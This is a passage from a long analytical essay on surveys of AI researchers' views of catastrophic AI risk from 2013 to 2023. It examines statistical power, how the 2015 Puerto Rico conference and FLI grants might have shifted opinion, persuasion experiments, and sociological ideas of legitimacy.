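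If the standard deviation is 15 points in both surveys, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/29 + 1/355), or about 2.9 points. A difference is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The smallest shift that the comparison could reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × 2.9, or about 8 points.

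The average probability of catastrophe would have had to double from the TOP100 figure of 8% to 16% for the surveys to have a good chance of detecting the change. If it had risen by half, to 12%, they would have missed the change nearly three times out of four.

Almost all of this imprecision comes from the small number of replies in 2013. If Grace's team had received replies from every machine learning researcher in the world, the detectable shift would have fallen only from 8.1 points to 7.8. Adding EETN to the baseline raises the number of earlier replies to 55 and lowers the detectable shift to about 6 points. This treats Greek AI researchers and the field's most-cited researchers as one population, which is questionable, though their answers were similar. Two surveys with 355 replies each could have detected a shift of about 3 points.

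For the score from −2 to +2, the 2016 standard deviation can be calculated rather than assumed. Zhang and colleagues report a standard error of 0.038 for the 2016 average, and their totals imply 354 answers, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 (0.038 × √354). If the TOP100 answers were equally varied, the smallest shift the comparison could reliably detect is just under 0.4. A shift of that size would require a typical respondent to move ten percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst. The observed difference was less than 0.01, with a 95% margin of error of ±0.27.

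These calculations are approximate. The formula works best when samples are large or answers are spread evenly around the mean, but the TOP100 sample is small and its answers are skewed.

### The dates researchers gave

If researchers had come to expect HLMI much sooner, that would have been a reason to take its risks more seriously, even if they thought the risks were no greater. The predicted dates are easier to compare, because both teams published medians. The comparison should use only the half of the 2016 sample whom Grace's team asked to name years, as Müller and Bostrom had asked their respondents to do, because those asked for probabilities gave later dates.

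| Median number of years until HLMI is | TOP100, 2013 | EETN, 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% likely | 11 | 7 | 15 |
| 50% likely | 37 | 37 | 40 |
| 90% likely | 57 | 80 | 100 |

Every date given in 2016 was further away than in 2013. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2050 to about 2057, which was 37 years away when the question was asked in 2013 and 40 years away in 2016. Müller and Bostrom had remarked that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead whenever they are made. These forecasts are more distant than that, but they too moved later as time passed.

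Grace wrote for AI Impacts that the later dates were surprising, given how much machine learning had progressed between the surveys, but less so in view of the new definition. Her team had made the definition of HLMI stricter, partly because it feared that people had taken the term to mean a fairly low level of performance. A more demanding milestone should take longer to reach, so the stricter definition may well account for the whole three-year difference, and it could hide a real move towards earlier dates.

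The make-up of the two groups probably had the opposite effect, making the 2016 forecasts earlier. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates, and they were probably far more numerous in the 2016 sample than in TOP100. Those who had studied in North America gave a forecast of 74 years, twice as long as the TOP100 median. The two figures come from different methods, and the 74-year figure includes people whom the team asked for probabilities, so the true gap is smaller. But the comparison doesn't suggest that American researchers had moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

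Müller and Bostrom published standard deviations for the dates, which show why medians are better to compare than means here. The TOP100 answers for a 50% chance had a mean of 2072 and a standard deviation of 110 years, because a few respondents chose very late years. With only 29 replies, a comparison of means could reliably detect only a shift of nearly 60 years or more, however large the 2016 sample. The 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the ninth to the twenty-first of the 29 answers in date order, but identifying those years would require the missing raw data.

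Both surveys also included a question about what would follow HLMI. The median TOP100 respondent gave a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance that they would do so within thirty. In 2016 the medians were 10% and 50%. The 2016 question had changed in ways that make a quick leap more plausible, which could explain the higher two-year figure even if researchers were not taking a sudden leap more seriously. Respondents started from machines that already outdid people at every task, and machines that were only "vastly cheaper" would count as vastly better. The rise from 5% to 10% is also small compared with the variation among answers. Using Müller and Bostrom's figure for all respondents would make the thirty-year median appear to fall from 75% to 50%, which is another effect of including the conference groups.

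### Worry, support and respectability

These results do not support Conn's statement that few AI researchers were worried at the start of 2015 and that this "all changed quickly". The estimated probability of catastrophe barely changed, the overall outlook did not change, and the predicted dates moved slightly later. With the assumed standard deviation, the 95% range for the change in "extremely bad" runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 7, so the data are consistent with either a modest increase or a modest decrease in worry.

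The comparison is some evidence against Conn's claim if she meant a dramatic change, but hardly any if she meant a small one. In the two-kinds model, the observed averages of 8% and 9% would mean that 29% of researchers were worried in 2013 and 35% in 2016. If the share had instead jumped from 10% to 50%, the average would have risen from 4.7% to 11.5%, and the surveys would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting that. They detected no rise, though a biased baseline could have hidden one.

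The impact question also can't measure how urgent researchers thought the risk was. A researcher might have given catastrophe an 8% chance in 2013 without worrying about it, then heard Russell's argument and given the same 8% in 2016 while thinking it urgent. The 2016 answers about Russell's problem showed little urgency, but there may have been even less in 2013.

Nobody measured support for safety research before 2016, so it could have doubled between 2013 and 2016 or stayed at the same level for years. The closest thing to a baseline is the AAAI panel's 2009 report. In 2016, about half of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. Grace and colleagues now report that 167 people answered the question, which makes the margin of error between 7 and 8 points either way.

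One more question in 2013 would have only partly settled this, because with 29 replies from TOP100 the comparison could have reliably detected only a rise of about 25 points, such as from a quarter of researchers to a half. It would still have been a fair test of a claim as strong as Conn's, and a much better one than the test of worry, since her words suggest roughly a change from a small minority to half the field.

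There is no measurement of respectability from before or after the conference. Neither team asked whether respondents would feel comfortable raising long-term risk with colleagues, or whether they thought a grant application on the subject would harm their careers. The closest question in 2016 was about dates. Grace's team asked some respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. More than half answered "not much", as she reported for AI Impacts, but their forecasts differed enormously. If researchers misjudged their colleagues' views about dates, they may also have misjudged their views about danger, but nobody asked them about this.

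## What later repeats of the 2016 questions say about when opinion moved

The share of machine learning authors who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. This is the only large rise in support that any survey has measured, and it came after the conference year. The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022.

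These figures come from repeats of the 2016 survey. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, one of Grace's co-authors, led a survey of authors from the same two conferences and recontacted the people who had answered in 2016. AI Impacts reran the original questionnaire with few changes in 2022 and 2023, adding four publication venues in 2023. Grace ran it again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys describes as "coming soon".

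The table shows the items that date from 2016. The 2019 figure for priority comes from Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | NIPS and ICML authors, 2015 | NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML authors, 2018, plus 2016 respondents | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2021 | Authors at six venues, 2022 |
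| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 524 (17%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| **Extremely bad outcome** | | | | |
| Median probability | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability | 9% | 7% | 14% | 9% |
| Number of answers | about 350 | 373 | 559 | 2,704 |
| **Russell's problem** | | | | |
| At least moderately important | 70% | – | 82% | 86% |
| At least as valuable to work on as other problems | 36% | – | 60% | 70% |
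| Number of answers | not given | – | not given | about 1,320 |
| **Priority for safety research** | | | | |
| More or much more | 49% | 68% (different definition) | 68% | 70% |
| Number of answers | 167 | up to 524 | 263 | 1,329 |

### When support rose

The 19-point rise in support between 2016 and 2022 has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. All of the increase came from the share who wanted "much more" priority, which rose from 14% to 33%, while "more" stayed at 35% and "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%.

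The true rise may have been larger, because respondents rated priority relative to current levels, and safety research was a bigger field in 2022 than in 2016.

Opinion on Russell's problem moved even further. The share who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI rose from 36% in 2016 to 60% in 2022. AI Impacts does not give the number of answers for either year, but a 24-point gap would be far outside the margin of error even with 150 answers in each. Conn wrote in December 2015 that most researchers accepted the case for considering safety sooner rather than later. That describes opinion about this problem in 2022 much better than in 2015.

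The 2019 survey also found 68% in favour of more priority. If that figure is comparable, the whole rise happened within about three years of the 2016 survey. But Zhang and colleagues had rewritten the definition of AI safety after consulting AI safety researchers, and warned that the new wording might explain the difference. Their definition was about making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. The 2016 definition was about minimising risks, and its examples included long-term existential risks.

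AI Impacts returned to the old definition in 2022 and got 68%, the same as in 2019. Either the rewording had made little difference and opinion had stopped changing by 2019, or the rewording had inflated the 2019 figure and opinion rose to that level later. The published data don't show which, so the rise can only be dated with confidence to between mid-2016 and mid-2022.

In 2023, half of the respondents saw an extra example of safety research, about reducing bias in AI models, and their answers were practically the same as everyone else's. This is mildly reassuring about the 2019 figure, although adding one example is a much smaller change than replacing the definition.

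The 2022 survey closed in August, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next was in October 2023, after two open letters about the dangers of AI, one of them from FLI, had also attracted worldwide attention. Grace and colleagues report that researchers' date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Yet support for more safety research rose only from 68% to 70%, well within the margin of error. The share who ranked Russell's problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%, though more researchers thought it worth working on. Evidently, researchers' answers can stay much the same through a year of intense publicity, which is a reason not to treat the publicity of 2015 as evidence of what they thought.

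### Whether researchers also expected more danger

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every wave except 2019, when it was 2%. The mean was 9% in 2016, rose to 14% in 2022, and returned to 9% in 2023. It rose in 2022 because a large minority was very worried. That year, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it no chance.

The 2022 peak may be partly due to people quitting the questionnaire early. Only 559 of the 738 respondents (76%) answered the impact question that year, compared with 97% in 2023, when AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each. If those who quit were mostly unworried, the 2022 mean was too high. But the mean would still have been about 11% if they had all answered 0%, so quitting can't explain all of the difference from 2016.

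Researchers also became less optimistic about HLMI, but apparently only after 2019. Looking only at the worst outcome hides this change. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. On the scale from +2 (certain to be extremely good) to −2 (certain to be extremely bad), the average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that Zhang and colleagues did not find significant. Applying the same formula to the published means gives 0.29 for 2022 and 0.39 for 2023, both lower than the 2016 score by more than chance would readily explain.

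Support for safety research and expectations of catastrophe don't seem to have changed together. In 2019 support was already at 68% by the new definition, while respondents' overall outlook was more optimistic than in the other three surveys. One likely reason is that many researchers wanted protection from more ordinary harms. When Zhang's team asked how important it was to manage 13 issues over the next ten years, the top five included biased criminal justice decisions, unsafe self-driving cars and loss of privacy. Researchers rated keeping AI aligned with human values as significantly less important than the American public did.

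The 2023 answers fit this explanation. Of 11 possible harms, respondents were most concerned about false information such as deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. 55% thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Whether the same people changed their minds

Paul Christiano pointed out in the discussion of Grace's 2024 post that non-response bias interferes less with observing how a community's views change than with measuring its views at one time. If worried researchers are always somewhat more likely to reply, every wave overstates concern, and the errors partly cancel when waves are compared.

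That only works if the bias stays about the same, and it may have changed because the surveys had become better known. According to the FAQ, the 2016 survey became the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so more people invited in 2022 could have guessed that it would ask about catastrophe. Measured support for safety research could have risen from 49% to 68% with no change in opinion only if supporters had become 2.2 times as likely to reply, relative to everyone else, as they were in 2016. A factor of 1.5, roughly the most that Christiano thought likely, would have raised the figure only to 59%.

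The growth of the field is a more serious complication. Grace's team contacted 1,634 authors in 2016. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 in 2022, a random half of its list, so the population had grown roughly fivefold. Even if everyone on the first list had still been publishing at the two conferences, they would have made up only about a fifth of the second. In that case, if 49% of them still wanted more priority for safety research, 73% support among the newcomers would have been enough to produce the 68% in the 2022 survey, even if no one had changed their mind.

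The same researchers have to be surveyed twice to show whether they changed their minds or whether different people answered the later survey. Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016 and heard back from 84, but they could match only 49 people's forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether these people had become more worried or more supportive of safety research. AI Impacts also recontacted earlier respondents in 2022 to compare their answers over time, but its summary of that year's survey gives no separate results for them.

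### What remains unknown about 2015

A series that starts in May 2016 can't show what happened in 2015. The numbers in the table are consistent with either a small or a large rise before the series began. If 45% of machine learning researchers already wanted more priority for safety research in 2014, the share rose four points in the period around the conference and 19 in the following six years. If only 10% wanted it in 2014, the share rose 39 points in the earlier period, about twice as much as in the later one.

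The sympathy for such research on the 2009 AAAI panel makes the second history somewhat less plausible, though one small panel is thin evidence. The later surveys do limit how much the events of 2015 could have changed opinion. In mid-2016, about half of researchers still did not want safety research to have more priority, and nearly two thirds thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than other problems.

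### How far the arguments had spread by 2025

People can support safety research without knowing the arguments about long-term risk. In 2019, only 3% of respondents said they had never heard of AI safety, and 15% said they were very familiar with it, which the questionnaire described as having worked on the topic. But respondents were rating their familiarity with "AI safety", a broad term that covers much more than catastrophe.

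In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked respondents to rate how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, a response rate of 10%. Most of the people on his list had written papers for NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, around 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

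| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it: all | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (fitting a model by reducing its errors on example data) | 43% | 26% |

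The second premise of Russell's argument is called instrumental convergence. Field writes in his summary that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but this contradicts his table, in which 37% knew at least a little about it.

Researchers can know an idea without knowing its name, however. Empirical risk minimisation describes what most machine learning researchers do when they train a model, yet 43% of respondents said they had little or no familiarity with the term. When Field described the idea behind instrumental convergence in plain words, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. So more researchers probably knew the argument than knew the terms for it.

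In the same survey, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated and 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered all three questions, at least a fifth thought researchers should be concerned about risks they also considered overstated.

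These numbers are rough. The percentages Field gives for respondents' occupations fit a total of 86 people, not 111, so about a quarter may have skipped that question. Safety researchers made up 9% of those who answered it, and Field had recruited most of them through the fellowship. Leaving them out would lower the 77% only to about 75%, but people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

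The least concerned respondents knew the least about these concepts, and Field concludes that anyone trying to communicate AI safety should begin by explaining them. That would help if ignorance caused their lack of concern. But they could also know little because they were unconcerned, since people who think a danger is remote have little reason to read about it. Nobody gave a comparable test in 2015, so Field's survey can't show how much more familiar the arguments had become. But a decade after the conference, most of the academics in his sample still knew little or nothing about one of the central arguments, at least by name.

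## Whether the conference and grants could have caused a change

Researchers may have become somewhat more worried between 2013 and 2016, but by too little for the surveys to detect. Better surveys of the same kind might have revealed such a rise, but they could not have shown that the Puerto Rico conference or the FLI grants caused it. FLI invited or funded too few people to shift the average for a whole field directly. Several other events in the same three years could also have changed researchers' minds.

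### How many researchers the events reached directly

About 80 people attended the conference and FLI funded 37 projects, which makes 117 people if each project counts as one. Grace's team contacted 1,634 authors in 2016. Suppose that all 117 were among those authors, and that each had raised their estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome by 20 percentage points. The average for the whole list would have risen by:

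(117 × 20) ÷ 1,634 ≈ 1.4 points

If these people had also been twice as likely as everyone else to answer the survey, the measured average would have risen by 2.7 points. The comparison with 2013 could reliably detect only a rise of about 8 points or more. To produce a rise of 8 points alone, the 117 would each have had to raise their estimate by 112 points, which is impossible. The effect on support for safety research could have been larger, but not by much. If all 117 had newly come to favour giving it more priority, the share in favour would have risen by 7 points, which is about the margin of error.

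Most of these assumptions are too generous. At least eight people named in the Future of Life Institute's conference photograph later won grants, including Russell, Bostrom, Grace and Thomas Dietterich, so they appear twice in the total of 117. Others at the conference, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were already extremely worried. Many of the rest were economists, lawyers or investors who would not have published at a machine learning conference. In its call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute expected to spend only about half of the money on computer science.

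The total is too low in that it leaves out researchers who applied for a grant and didn't get one. Writing a proposal might make a researcher take a subject more seriously. Counting each of the nearly 300 applications as a separate person, in addition to the 80 attendees, would raise the 1.4 points to 4.7, still well short of 8. But the first round required only a few hundred words about the project, a draft budget and a CV. FLI also gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable, so applicants had a reason to stress the long term whatever they believed.

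### Influence through other people

This calculation leaves out anyone who changed their mind because of the open letter, a colleague or the press, which are the most likely ways for a small meeting to influence a large field. Conn describes several occasions in 2015 when FLI's people spoke to researchers who had not been to Puerto Rico. Russell talked about the long-term future of AI to about 500 people at AAAI's annual conference that January. In July, Richard Mallah ran an FLI booth at ICML, where he discussed safety with hundreds of researchers. The list that Grace's team used included authors at that year's ICML, so Mallah may well have met some of the people the team later surveyed.

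For the average to rise by 8 points, about 40% of the authors, or 650 people, would have had to raise their estimates by 20 points each. Each of the 117 would then have had to persuade four or five others. That is conceivable over sixteen months, but 20 points is a large change to expect from a conversation or a newspaper article. Nobody recorded how many people changed their minds after hearing one of these talks.

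The grants had less time to influence researchers than the conference did. According to Kumar, FLI expected most projects to start by September 2015, eight months before the survey opened. That is not usually enough time to finish research and for others to read it, but it is enough to hire a student and give some talks. Dietterich, for example, used his presidential address to AAAI in February 2016 to discuss how to make AI robust. Percy Liang, another grant holder, presented two papers at an ICML workshop in June, when the survey was about to close. Any effect of the grants on the 2016 answers therefore probably came more from the announcement, the talks and the availability of money than from research results.

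The grants also underrepresented part of the field that Grace's team surveyed. Open Philanthropy said that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was "somewhat under-represented" among the funded projects. Deep learning was behind much of the recent progress in AI and a major subject at both NIPS and ICML. Some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions had withdrawn between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that a long application was not worth the effort for a modest grant, especially after FLI had told finalists that it was more likely to fund requests for less than $100,000, but it had not been able to ask those who withdrew. It also thought that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, in which case the grants made less difference than one would expect from their total.

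### What else happened between the surveys

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | Rapid progress in deep learning |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| October 2014 | Elon Musk calls AI probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence |
| December 2014 | Stephen Hawking warns that full AI could end the human race |
| 2–5 January 2015 | **Puerto Rico conference** |
| Late January 2015 | Bill Gates says he is concerned about superintelligence |
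| 1 July 2015 | **FLI announces its grants** |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others launch OpenAI |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players |
| 3 May 2016 | Grace's team opens its survey |

Conn, who mentioned most of the 2015 events in her December article, did not try to say which had mattered most.

Progress in AI itself is the most obvious alternative explanation. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, about two thirds of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and only about a tenth said the first half. The median career had lasted six years, so for a typical respondent the second half began in 2013, the year Müller and Bostrom finished their survey. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* similarly attributes the new interest in safety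 to recent breakthroughs, which had made many experts take seriously the possibility of superintelligence within their lifetimes. At the conference, Selman had given much the same explanation for a change he thought had already happened.

This explanation also has a problem. If progress had worried researchers by making HLMI seem closer, they should have given earlier dates for it in 2016 than in 2013. They gave slightly later ones, though the stricter definition used in 2016 may explain that. Progress could also have worried them in another way, such as by showing how hard it was to explain what neural networks were doing.

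AlphaGo's victory came less than two months before the survey. In a post reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017), Scott Alexander named it, along with deep learning, as one of the main developments in AI since Müller and Bostrom's survey. Grace's team mentioned the match's two players in a question about one of its 32 narrow tasks. That question can't have influenced the answers about catastrophe, which respondents had already given. It could have influenced answers to the later questions about safety research, but only about one respondent in eight saw it.

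Some of these causes are hard to separate even in principle. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, attended the conference, paid for most of the grants and helped found OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, also attended the conference. If the launch of OpenAI made some researchers more concerned, the conference and the book might both be partly responsible.

A comparison between 2013 and 2016 measures only the combined effect of everything that happened in between. If the true rise was one point, the conference might have contributed nothing, or it might have added three points while something else, such as irritation at newspaper stories about killer robots, took away two.

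### What Grace's team could have asked

In its 2016 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It did not ask when they had done this thinking, whether they had changed their minds, or whether they had attended the conference, signed the open letter or received a grant.

Such questions would have been easy to add, but they would have done little to settle whether the conference and grants changed opinions. Even if all 117 people had been on the list, only about 25 would have been among the 352 respondents at the usual response rate. If the standard deviation was 15 points, as the earlier calculations assumed, the survey could have reliably detected only a difference of about 9 points or more between these 25 and the other respondents. Even a difference that large would have been ambiguous, since people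 may have gone to Puerto Rico because they were already worried. Asking respondents what they used to think would also have been unreliable, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

### Studies that could have found an effect

The simplest improvement would have been to ask the same people twice. People differ from each other much more than they usually differ from their earlier selves, so a repeat survey measures change more precisely. If *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers, the standard deviation of the individual changes is:

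*s* × √(2(1 − *r*))

With *s* = 15 points and *r* = 0.7, this is 11.6 points. If all 29 TOP100 respondents had answered again in 2016, comparing their answers could have reliably detected an average shift as small as about 6 points. Comparing two separate samples of 29 could have reliably detected only shifts of about 11 points or more. Müller and Bostrom had promised anonymity, which would have made it hard to match the two sets of answers. They could have made matching possible by asking each respondent to make up a code word and use it both times.

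A repeat survey would still measure the effect of everything that happened between the two dates. Isolating the conference's effect requires a comparison group, and the best available one was the researchers FLI invited who did not attend. Suppose attendees' average estimate rose from 10% to 16% during 2015, while the average among those who did not attend rose from 8% to 11%. The second group's three-point rise is a guess at how much the attendees' estimate would have risen without the conference, so the conference would account for the other three points.

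The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could have surveyed attendees about risk before and after the conference. It had planned the meeting at least six months in advance, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, so it had time to send a questionnaire with the invitations. It also polled the AI researchers who came, and FLI's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* reports that their median date for human-level AI was 2045. Polls about risk on the first evening and last morning would have taken a few minutes each.

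The comparison would work only if the people who declined were otherwise similar to those who attended. Someone who declined because the conference began on 2 January is a good match for an attendee, but someone who thought the subject was silly is not. Attendees would also have talked to their colleagues afterwards, and any influence on the comparison group would make the conference look less effective than it was. With only 40 researchers in each group, the comparison could have reliably detected only differences of about 7 points or more.

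The grants offered a cleaner test because FLI's reviewers ranked the full proposals and funded them from the top until the money ran out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff probably had proposals of similar quality and similar opinions, so a later difference between them would be good evidence of the grants' effect. Open Philanthropy's contribution lowered the cutoff and brought in projects that it thought FLI would almost certainly have rejected otherwise. But it chose the amount so as to include all the proposals that the reviewers considered strongest. If the cutoff therefore fell at a natural gap in quality, the applicants on either side were less alike than they would otherwise have been.

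With ten applicants on each side, such a comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 points in their estimates of risk. It would also measure the effect of money on people who already wanted to do this research, not whether the grants had persuaded anyone else. FLI kept the rejected proposals confidential, so only FLI could identify the applicants who narrowly missed funding. It can no longer find out what they believed in 2016, but it could still check whether the winners went on to publish more about safety than they did.

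### The essay experiment of 2016

At least two studies have measured people's views before and after they encountered arguments about AI risk, but neither sampled AI researchers. The first took place on Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, in September 2016, a few months after Grace's survey. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes how he assigned readers one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether the universe is a simulation.

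Readers rated how concerned they were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10, and their average rose by half a point. The four groups that read about AI ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group, with no significant differences between the four. Alexander asked only half of the readers for a rating beforehand, in case giving one made people feel they ought to raise it later. The two halves gave similar answers afterwards. A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained.

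The placebo group strengthens the experiment, because other news that month should have affected all five groups equally. But readers could usually tell whether their essay was meant to persuade them. The commenter suntzuanime suggested that some had reported more concern out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander replied that several people in the placebo group had been puzzled about what their essay had to do with AI, so not everyone had worked out the design. This only partly answers the objection, because the readers who needed to be unaware of the purpose were the ones reading about AI.

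Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, only 2,347 took the second. Another commenter wondered whether the readers who dropped out were the unconvinced ones. Their absence could not explain the original rise, which Alexander measured in a single session, but it could have made the effect seem to last longer than it did. The second survey, Alexander's *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, also had no option at first for people whose birth dates ended in 8, who made up half of the placebo group. He corrected the form when a reader complained.

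### The Harvard event of 2026

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an event more like a conference. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes discussing the argument with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and answered audience questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the same questionnaire before and after.

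Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares emphasise the median's rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer, 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

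| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Answers shifted most among the people who knew least. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in that group could easily be due to chance. Alexander had found no clear pattern like this among his readers. Those with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 overall, but he did not think the difference meant much.

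The Harvard study had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares did not contact the audience again, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. Soares was assessing the effect of his own talk, and people who had just heard it may have felt some pressure to agree, although their answers were anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and started out far more worried than AI researchers were in any of Grace's surveys. Only eight of the 89 were academics.

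These results still suggest that the 20-point shift assumed in the calculation of direct reach was too large. If the 117 attendees and grant holders had moved by 12 points each, like the Harvard newcomers, the average for all 1,634 authors would have risen by 0.9 points. Even if every author had heard such a talk and moved by the 6 points typical of the whole Harvard audience, the 2013 and 2016 surveys would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the change.

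## What opinion surveys cannot show about legitimacy

The surveys of 2012–13 and 2016 can't show whether long-term risk became a more legitimate subject for AI researchers. Both teams asked respondents for their own views. Legitimacy also depends on what researchers believe their colleagues think, and a conference or a grant programme can change those beliefs without changing anyone's private opinion.

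### What sociologists mean by legitimacy

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, defined legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what someone does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some group. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, say that most later research on organisations follows this definition, but they prefer to leave out "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation. The same distinction is useful for a research topic, since a computer scientist may find a colleague's subject dull and still think it proper for a scientist to study.

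The definition leaves open whose perception counts. Max Weber noticed that people often obey rules they privately disagree with, because they presume that most others accept them. In their review of the field, *Legitimacy as a social process*, Johnson, Dowd and Ridgeway (2006) conclude that legitimacy depends on apparent consensus, which need not be real. Sociologists therefore distinguish *propriety*, a person's own judgement that something is acceptable, from *validity*, the shared perception that the group accepts it. In *The "Macro" and the "Micro" of Legitimacy*, Bitektine and Haack (2015) give the example of local hockey fans, who often consider it bad form to criticise the home team even when it keeps losing. Every fan might privately think the team hopeless, and a newcomer would still conclude that they all admired it.

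*Legitimacy Revisited* (Haack, Schilke and Zucker, 2020) adds a third term, *consensus*, for the actual agreement among people's private judgements. Suppose that 90 out of 100 AI researchers privately consider long-term risk a proper subject for research, but all 100 believe that most of the others would laugh at it. Propriety is high for 90 of them and there is a good deal of consensus, yet the subject has almost no validity. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic would probably avoid it.

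At best, the two surveys measured propriety. The 2016 question about how much priority society should give to safety research came closest, because respondents had to judge what ought to happen. The impact question is a weaker measure, because a forecast of catastrophe isn't an opinion about what scientists should study. Adding up the individual answers gives an estimate of consensus, but no question in either survey provides an estimate of validity.

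### Private concern and perceived acceptance

Private concern and perceived acceptance can combine in four ways:

| | Researchers think their colleagues accept the subject | Researchers think their colleagues reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Many are privately concerned** | Open concern | Hidden concern |
| **Few are privately concerned** | Apparent concern | Open dismissal |

An anonymous opinion survey can measure whether AI researchers are concerned about long-term risk, but not whether they express their views openly. Public letters and applause are better evidence of openness, since they are what researchers see of each other. If researchers went from hidden to open concern in 2015, the change would have looked dramatic to anyone at a conference, but perfectly accurate surveys of private opinion before and after would have found no change. If they went from open dismissal to hidden concern,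 the surveys would have found a large rise in concern that nobody in the field had noticed.

Hidden and apparent concern both involve *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes an early case from a survey of American college students by the psychologist Daniel Katz. Most white fraternity members told Katz they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, but they consistently voted to keep them out. Their other answers showed that they did so because those in favour of admission believed most members disagreed with them.

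People can also overestimate how common a view is among their peers. A 1972 study at Vassar, a college with a liberal reputation, found that students thought their peers more liberal than they were, because the most liberal students and staff were the most vocal. In a large group, people can't observe everyone, so they judge from the members they happen to see. Most AI researchers in 2015 had to judge their colleagues' views this way, and the evidence they saw included the competing collections of quotations from a few famous colleagues.

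Miller also points out that a widespread change in private attitudes changes a norm only after the group recognises that its attitudes have changed, which can take years. During and after the American civil rights movement, many white Americans stopped supporting segregation but went along with it because they believed most other white people still wanted it.

### How behaviour can change while opinions stay the same

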